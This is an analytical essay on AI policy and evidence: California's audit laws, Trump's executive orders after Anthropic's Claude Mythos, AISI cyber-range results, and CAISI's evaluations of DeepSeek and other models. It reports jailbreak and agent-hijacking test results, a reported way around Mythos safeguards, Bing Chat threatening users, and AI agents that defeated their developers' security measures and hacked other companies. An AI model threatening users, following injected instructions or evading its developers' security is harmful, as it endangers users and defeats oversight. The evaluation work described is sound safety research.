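Casper and colleagues cite Newsom's veto message and Lofgren's letter as examples of demands for evidence that can prevent the evidence from being gathered. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn most about harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, so a government that waits for proof will tend to ignore new kinds of failure. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

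The venture capitalist Martin Casado, of Andreessen Horowitz, argues instead that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to that of earlier computer systems. It is reasonable to ask how much danger any single model adds, since a search engine can also find instructions for making a poison. But making this a condition for all new rules requires stating how much added danger would be enough to justify them.

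Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, took a middle position in 2024, when he and 16 co-authors wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues replied that the group's proposed steps were too vague to carry out, and that five of the 17 co-authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

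By June 2025 the two sides agreed on a lot. Bommasani and colleagues argue in the California report that evidence includes theory, simulation and comparison with past cases. For example, people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. Like Casper and colleagues, they use tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings. They also explain how regulation can produce the evidence it needs. If developers must publish their safety plans and test results, outsiders can compare what companies promised with what they did. Legal protection lets researchers probe released models without the risk of being sued or losing their accounts, which they now face under many companies' terms of service. Incident reports reveal harms that the tests missed, and officials can then adjust the rules.

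This leaves disagreement about more burdensome measures, such as liability for harm or the power to stop a release. A duty to publish information is useful even if the danger turns out to be small, so it needs little proof in advance. Stopping a release could destroy a good deal of value if the danger is not real, so it makes sense to require more proof. The evidence dilemma remains, though, because a disclosure law may take years to produce a clear answer about the danger.

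After demanding evidence, Newsom had a report within nine months and signed a law within a year, so the demand did not lead to open-ended delay. But California still went without the stronger duties in SB 1047, and in 2026 Newsom himself began to reconsider one of them.

### The early warnings about biological weapons

Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates used the threat of AI-designed pathogens to get politicians' attention and left some politicians more alarmed than the facts justified. In Leicht's view, the advocates lost credibility when studies suggested that existing models added little to the danger. Leicht compared this to the boy who cried wolf and expected officials to doubt later, better-supported warnings as a result.

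Leicht does not accuse the advocates of lying. Their written warnings were usually careful, but politicians remembered the most frightening scenarios after short meetings and press coverage. He also accepts that the evidence for the risks is strong, and that his advice to wait for a better moment is less convincing if dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. His claim about credibility is the weakest part of his argument, because he names no official who stopped listening.

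The system cards of 2025 partly answer Leicht's article. Within six months of its publication, OpenAI was reporting that its models were close to helping novices with known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. A warning about future models can be right even when a study of current models finds little danger. But the system cards do not justify advocates' claims to politicians that the danger had already arrived. They also do not show that a novice had made a weapon with a model's help, since both companies were reporting what they suspected or could not exclude.

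California officials show little sign of having stopped believing these warnings. In September 2026 Newsom cited "apparent attempts" to make biological weapons with AI among his reasons for further action. Leicht also expected SB 1047's opponents to regroup against the next safety bill, but several of the largest companies stayed out of the fight over SB 53. That bill required much less of them, so it did not fully test his prediction.

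### The auditing laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls meet state law. These auditors must have no financial or other interest likely to impair their judgment, and they may not review their own earlier work. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in AI risk.

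Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The main incentive to hire one is that a court may consider the audit if someone later sues the developer over harm from its model. A third law from the same week requires independent audits, but only of companion chatbots' safety for children, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

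*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, credits Newsom's first expert panel with one of the main ideas behind SB 813. Fathom, an advocacy group, sponsored the bill, and the Omidyar Network and the Alliance for Secure AI supported it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI backed both laws on the day of the signing and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. Supporting a voluntary scheme committed OpenAI to little, so its support earlier that year for an Illinois bill requiring yearly audits, which Anthropic also supported, is better evidence that its position had changed.

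The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed California's AB 1405, partly because AI auditing had almost no professional standards. TechNet then opposed SB 813, which would help create such standards, arguing that each state would end up with different rules. The Business Software Alliance made a similar argument. The groups' position is consistent if they want a single national standard, and their response to the Obernolte and Trahan draft will be a good test of whether they do.

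Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought forward their deadlines and asked for advice on requiring outside verification of developers' safety reports, placing auditors inside AI companies, and creating a "kill switch" for advanced models. SB 1047 had included a kill switch requirement, as CBS News noted in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Newsom justified the order by citing AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies.

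This is stronger evidence than SB 53 that new information changed Newsom's position, because he was now considering a duty he had once rejected. But the information came mainly from incidents, and he also had political reasons to act. Many people expected him to run for president, and he contrasted his approach with President Trump's reliance on the companies to regulate themselves.

A new panel of four experts delivered recommendations in November that include mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on using AI to design more advanced AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also suggested that the state, not the developer, might assign auditors to companies. In October, Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that evaluators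 feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they depend on for work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators could introduce bills based on the recommendations from 7 December, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign them.

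## Claude Mythos and the White House

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight. That order had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. His administration later lifted export controls on AI chips and threatened to sue states that enforced their own AI laws. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press comment, describes Trump as following the advice of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House "AI czar". In October 2025 Sacks called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*). He meant that the company was frightening officials into writing rules that would suit it.

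The White House resisted any rule that might slow AI companies down, but it had not given up testing. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had been examining new models since the Biden years. Officials were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead security tests of AI systems used by federal, state and local governments. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), that plan predated the release of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that soon dominated the debate.

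On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Eight weeks later, Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before releasing them. Officials had at least two sources of evidence about Mythos, only one of which was independent, so the timing does not establish that an independent test changed the government's mind.

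### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic gave the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything comparable. According to Fortune (2026), the programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first for a model it was not selling.

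This was a developer's account of its own product. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, so its warning deserves more belief than one that cost nothing. But the announcement also advertised Anthropic as the maker of the world's most powerful hacking system, and sceptics suspected exaggeration. According to Epoch AI, a research group that compiled the public evidence on Mythos, they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a fair objection to the claim that releasing Mythos would have been disastrous, but it does little to show that Mythos was weak, since both models may be capable of serious attacks.

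### What AISI tested

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results after Anthropic's announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The evaluation began with "capture the flag" hacking exercises. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

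Those exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine many. AISI had therefore built a cyber range, a simulated company network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

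Three successes in ten attempts is a poor estimate of how often the model would succeed. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The three successes do show that Mythos could succeed, which no earlier model had done. The average number of steps also supports AISI's description of Mythos as a step up, because it includes information from the failed attempts.

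The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff defending it and lacked common security tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the test did not measure whether Mythos would attack unprompted. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed on a different range, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. That result was hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing section before reaching the industrial part.

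That result was soon out of date. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The increase from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. In February, AISI had estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. It reported that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" this pace, but it did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*).

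AISI therefore confirmed part of what Anthropic had claimed by showing that Mythos could carry out a long attack by itself in favourable conditions. AISI had not yet studied how well such models find weaknesses in real systems, which was the danger that led Anthropic to set up Project Glasswing. It also gave no opinion on whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model.

### The order Trump cancelled

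American officials knew of Mythos in February, one of them told Politico, and by April they were worried about what it could do to critical infrastructure. They then met privately several times with executives from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, which retells Politico's report. In early May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order that might include formal government review of new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block its release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

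The draft gave them most of what they wanted. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked version that mainly concerned the government's own defences. Agencies would strengthen their networks and hire more specialists, and the Treasury would run a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. A developer could ask whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model", under a threshold that the National Security Agency (NSA) would set using classified tests. If it did, the developer could give the government up to 90 days' access before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the text expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it was about as mild as a serious response could be. Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic's staff, according to Lawfare, which published the analysis.

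Some in the industry still considered 90 days too long and asked for 14. By contrast, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement urged him to make tests of advanced models compulsory.

Sacks had left his job as AI czar in March and was now co-chair of the president's technology advisory council. Officials briefed him on the order in the week of the signing, and he told them he could live with it, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*. On the evening of 20 May he began to object. The next morning he called Trump without telling White House staff, according to anonymous sources cited in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). He said the companies were already cooperating, and that government review before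 release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. He also feared that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and would do nothing to endanger the country's lead over China.

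Sacks may not have been solely responsible for the delay. The Washington Post also named Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk denied it and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) also assigns Zuckerberg a key role. Several chief executives could not attend at short notice, which may have contributed to the delay. Trump himself was not keen on the order, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

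Sacks reportedly objected to the cost of review and to what a later government might do with it. AISI's test measured how well Mythos could hack, so repeating it would not have answered either objection.

### The order he signed

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, less than two weeks later. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it cut the government's maximum period of access from 90 days in the May draft to 30, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies had to consult.

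The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the agencies 60 days to design the scheme. The 30 days come before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", organisations selected to receive it early so they can strengthen their defences. They are not a fixed delay before public release. The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, based only on abilities useful in cyberattacks. Help with biological weapons, for example, would not bring a model under the order.

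Commentators disagreed about how much Trump had conceded. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* calls the new version "significantly pared-back", while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, considers it nearly identical to the leaked draft. Pompilio is closer to right about the text, since the draft was already voluntary and barred licensing. But Trump cut the waiting period by two-thirds, and that was the provision that would have burdened developers most.

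Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Some commentators had worried that the order would grow into something like the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before sale. Sacks answered that the order expressly forbade a licensing system, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative media site NewsBusters. A source told Axios that Sacks had himself secured the 30-day limit and had kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

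Sacks also wrote that the order should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and gave Mythos as his example. He had accused Anthropic of fearmongering, but he now accepted that its model was a real advance in hacking, though not that the advance justified giving the government power over releases. As the advocacy coalition framework predicts, he conceded a point of fact and some details of procedure but kept his policy core belief.

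Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, grudgingly welcomed the order. He liked the NSA's role in testing but called the order as a whole a "rehash" of Biden's 2023 order and of bills that already had bipartisan support. If he is right, the administration was partly relearning what Biden's administration already knew.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Within ten days of signing a voluntary order, the administration imposed far harsher restrictions on Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice and switched both models off worldwide, according to Mayer Brown's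 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy. In it, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

Press reports said a warning from an American company prompted the letter. In a private phone call, the company had told senior officials that researchers knew a way around the safeguards and could reach hacking abilities that Anthropic meant to block. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) identifies the caller as Andy Jassy of Amazon, whose cloud business belonged to Project Glasswing. The finding came from outside Anthropic's own published tests, but nobody else could examine it before officials acted.

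The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the department had published three opinions telling companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued.

The department reversed its decision within three weeks. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

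Meanwhile, the administration had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Mayer Brown describes a launch on 26 June that fits this account, though it does not name the company. The developer had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks. No law required the company to agree, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, an opponent of AI regulation, said the government's vetting was clearly "not voluntary at all".

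On 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted that, without a settled process, the White House would improvise its response to the next AI cyber threat under political pressure and would probably overreach. Something like this happened within three weeks. The June order had changed little by then because the agencies still had until August to design the scheme.

### Who moved and who did not

In May Politico's sources described three camps. Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary Emil Michael wanted more control because they feared hostile countries would exploit American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles stood between them and preferred a voluntary scheme. One official said Wiles was trying to keep to the middle but was "very much concerned". Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks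 could cause havoc in the banking system, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

Sacks's call surprised Bessent and Wiles, and they became more active after it. Over the following months they met other officials almost daily to discuss safeguards, and they persuaded Trump to sign the shorter order, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which also draws on the Journal. In June they pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models. So they were trying to make the government's response more orderly, which sometimes meant making it milder.

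Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has the clearest documented change of position. In May a colleague described him as "caught in the middle", looking for a scheme that would satisfy the industry and protect the government. By September he had joined Bessent and Wiles in urging Trump to take a stronger line.

These three resemble the framework's policy brokers, and new information seems to have changed policy through them in the June order. But the accounts come largely from anonymous officials, some of whom had just lost an argument with Sacks. Nobody recorded what Bessent, Wiles or Cairncross thought about AI testing before Mythos. Their jobs also gave them reasons to care about this particular danger, since banks are the Treasury's concern and hacking is Cairncross's whole portfolio.

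Sacks's side kept its position, with support from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. By September officials were considering a regulator funded by the AI industry, but Trump rejected the idea on the advice of Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk. He had earlier called warnings about unregulated AI a "HOAX", and on 14 September he wrote that the only control or guardrail AI needs "is a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as remarkably durable.

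Trump's conduct changed more than his stated policy did. His administration set up advance access to new models and, for 18 days, barred foreigners from using two of them. He kept describing regulation as a threat, and nothing he has said in public suggests that Mythos changed his view of AI.

### Did the tests cause any of this?

Mythos itself had some effect. The May draft and the June order were both about hacking, the danger that Anthropic had announced, and Sacks used Mythos to explain which models the order should cover. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the model partly inspired the May draft. AISI's test is much harder to connect to the American decisions. Officials had known of the model for about two months before Anthropic's announcement, and AISI published only after it. Neither Cai and colleagues nor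 Frazier and Rozenshtein mention AISI in their accounts of the cancelled order, and the signed text cites no tests. AISI may have made the threat more credible to officials who distrusted Anthropic, but no official has said so.

America's own evaluators had no more influence. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on what happened, and describes a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Politico did not list Fall among the officials who weighed in on the response to Mythos. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. CAISI has no legal power to make anyone listen, and in June the administration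 stopped it from publishing its assessments.

Transformer's judgement also rests partly on unnamed sources, and influence inside a government can be hard to see. Fall's briefings may have shaped the terms on which Commerce lifted the controls. Showing this would require a document recording that an official changed a decision because of a CAISI result, and no such document is public.

Some explanations for the change of policy do not involve an evaluation. The journalist Tina Nguyen, quoted in The Week, gives three causes: the alarm that Mythos caused among national security officials, new AI rules in other countries, and Sacks's departure as czar. Sacks left about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, so timing alone cannot separate the effect of his exit from that of Mythos. His absence probably made it easier for officials to draft the order. But he stopped it with one telephone call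 from outside the White House, so he still had influence over Trump without the title. Foreign rules are the least convincing explanation. They might make an American government want its own rules, but they do not explain why the order concerned only hacking or why it came when it did.

Thierer offers a fourth explanation, that the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Two actions in April are evidence of hostility. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over at CAISI, partly because it disliked the company, and on 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing. Hostility could explain why Commerce chose such a drastic remedy in June and applied it to one developer. It does much less to explain the orders, which covered every developer, or the delay to GPT-5.6, which affected OpenAI.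 In the spring, officials were also writing guidance to let federal agencies get around an earlier designation against Anthropic and use its new models, which they would have been unlikely to do if their priority was to take down the company.

Mythos probably turned a general worry about AI into a specific problem that the Treasury and the cyber director were responsible for handling. This seems to have happened mainly because Anthropic withheld the model and talked directly with officials. Sacks and his allies then determined how far the response went. The independent tests came too late or had too little standing to cause the initial shift or determine the extent of the response.

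### The same result in Britain

British officials put AISI's findings to more practical use. AISI ended its post by advising organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep full logs. It referred them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the two bodies published joint guidance on preparing for advanced AI. The advice follows from the result, since Mythos had succeeded against a network without active defenders. AISI also decided to build harder ranges with monitoring and live defences, because simulations without them could no longer distinguish the most capable models.

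AISI has no power over developers either, but Transformer reports that it has more influence within its government than CAISI has in Washington. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and its work informs regulation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The companies seem to value it too. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list weaknesses that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

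The comparison makes Britain look somewhat better than it should, because Britain had an easier task. Advising companies to install updates is easier than deciding whether an American developer may release its best model, and it didn't require any minister to give up a policy position. AISI's post also doesn't mention any British law or ministerial decision that changed because of the test. Britain had set up AISI more than two years earlier to produce such findings, so officials there already had somewhere to send the result. In Washington, the people who wanted to act on Mythos first had to persuade the president that the government should have a role.

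## The US testing centre: published reports, then silence

The Trump administration has publicised CAISI's findings about Chinese AI models more readily than its findings about American ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, set up the unit in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, on President Biden's orders. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also wanted it to look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI doesn't sell AI, but it is part of a department that wants American companies to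 beat foreign competitors.

### What CAISI found about DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek caused alarm in Washington in January 2025 with R1, a cheap and capable "open-weight" model that anyone could download and run on their own computers. That July, Trump directed CAISI in his AI Action Plan to study Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish the results. On 30 September, CAISI published a report comparing three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

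NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. The largest differences were in security. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as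 the American models did.

Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful. According to MeriTalk, it called the results preliminary and said it endorsed no model. In a post on X quoted by Tom's Hardware, Lutnick also warned against letting adversaries control AI. CAISI's tests aren't very relevant to that warning, because a Chinese developer does not control a copy of its model that an American company runs itself, although the copy may still be easy to hijack.

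Hartford objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. This is a good answer to anyone who cites the report as proof of spying, but CAISI's main security finding was that outsiders could easily misuse or hijack the models, which doesn't require malicious code or a backdoor.

The way CAISI runs the models also affects its comparisons. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a later Chinese model, CAISI says it downloads Chinese models to its own servers but reaches closed American ones through online services. Its safeguard tests left the American developers' extra filters on, and CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. The comparison is therefore more useful to a business that wants to host a Chinese model than to someone who uses DeepSeek's app.

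A tester could also favour one side by choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores. If a test flags 80% of insecure models and 20% of secure ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a model is insecure by 4. If the tester runs five such independent tests and reports only the worst result, they will report a flag for nearly every insecure model and for 67% of secure ones. A reported flag then multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

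CAISI guarded against this in its next major test of DeepSeek by committing to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), DeepSeek's own figures put that model level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

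chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converts ability into points. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The gap was much wider on CAISI's private programming test (78% against 44%) than on public science questions (96% against 90%). Keeping questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them.

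In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published this result even though it fit awkwardly with Lutnick's message, which is some evidence that the unit was not just producing material for the department's speeches.

### Officials who had already decided

Lutnick was hostile to DeepSeek before CAISI published anything. InvestingLive's *More from Lutnick* (2025) reports that in January 2025, as a nominee for his post, he said the Chinese had stolen American technology to build it. In March, according to Benzinga, he opposed having DeepSeek's app and website in the United States but wanted American companies and students to download the open model and build on it. He also proposed security evaluations.

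If the report changed his mind about anything, it was probably this approval of building on the downloaded model, because CAISI had found serious weaknesses that would matter to anyone who did so. But his remark about "relying on foreign AI" is too general to show whether he withdrew that approval. Some senators had also made up their minds before the report, and had warned Lutnick about DeepSeek's security in a letter two months earlier (U.S. Senate, 2025).

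President Trump had been more relaxed about DeepSeek. He first called its success a "wake-up call" (The Washington Times, 2025), then in February 2025 denied that it threatened national security and called it "a very good development" (Internet Governance Project, 2025). His response would have been a better test of the report's influence than Lutnick's, but no public statement links a change in his view to CAISI's findings.

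The Commerce Department may have had much of the evidence long before using it. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, August 2026), a former State Department official says that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results "languish[ed]" for months while Commerce's leaders could not decide what to do. This is the account of one person, who favours restrictions on Chinese AI. If it is accurate, Commerce published its findings on DeepSeek only after the White House had adopted a policy that called for them.

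DeepSeek does not appear to have answered the report publicly. CAISI's warnings also did not keep Chinese models out of American products. The former official notes that two large coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have built in models from the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai).

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, revised his opinion of Chinese AI, though apparently not because of CAISI. Early in July 2026 he said Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was on a par with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Model GLM-5.2 Poses Challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a minor source that mistakes two Chinese models for American ones. He had previously thought the American lead was larger. Two weeks later, CAISI published its assessment, which found GLM-5.2 roughly equal to an OpenAI model from the previous December, so by that measure Sacks was now underestimating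 the American lead.

### What stopped, and what continued

In May 2026, the month after the White House forced Collin Burns out as director, CAISI removed from its website an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials ordered the removal while they completed the June executive order on advance access to models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Soon after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST took over temporarily.

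CAISI still published some assessments. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, published on 17 July, found that the model would help with attacks on software but resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models. Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers finished within a week of the model's launch, before Moonshot was due to let the public download it.

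Both reports concerned Chinese models, which suggests that officials enforced the halt mainly where results might embarrass American companies or create pressure to regulate them. CAISI still published some American scores, but only for comparison with Chinese models. In its GLM-5.2 report, Claude Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available marks on a test of writing software exploits, and GLM-5.2 earned 21%.

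Officials also left out some results that would have suited them. CAISI's earlier evaluation of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, measured censorship. NIST reported that the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The GLM-5.2 report has no such section, although the Action Plan had asked for this research. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing these results. The administration has given no public reason, and a wish to make American AI look good would not explain the omission well.

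### The case for secrecy

No official has publicly explained the June halt in any detail. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) connects it to a move towards classified testing by national security agencies. Those agencies have a reasonable case for some secrecy. An attacker could learn from a full report on a model's hacking ability which model to use and which safeguards to attack, perhaps before the developer has fixed them. Testers may also rely on secret knowledge of how hostile states operate. These are better reasons to withhold methods and unfixed weaknesses than to withhold overall scores, which CAISI continued to publish for some American models.

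Rivalry between officials may also have contributed. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats.

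OpenAI wanted the government to give more money and responsibility to CAISI, the office that tests its products, which is an unusual position for a company to take. OpenAI praised CAISI's technical skill, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer a civilian tester that couldn't delay a release over security agencies that might persuade the president to block one.

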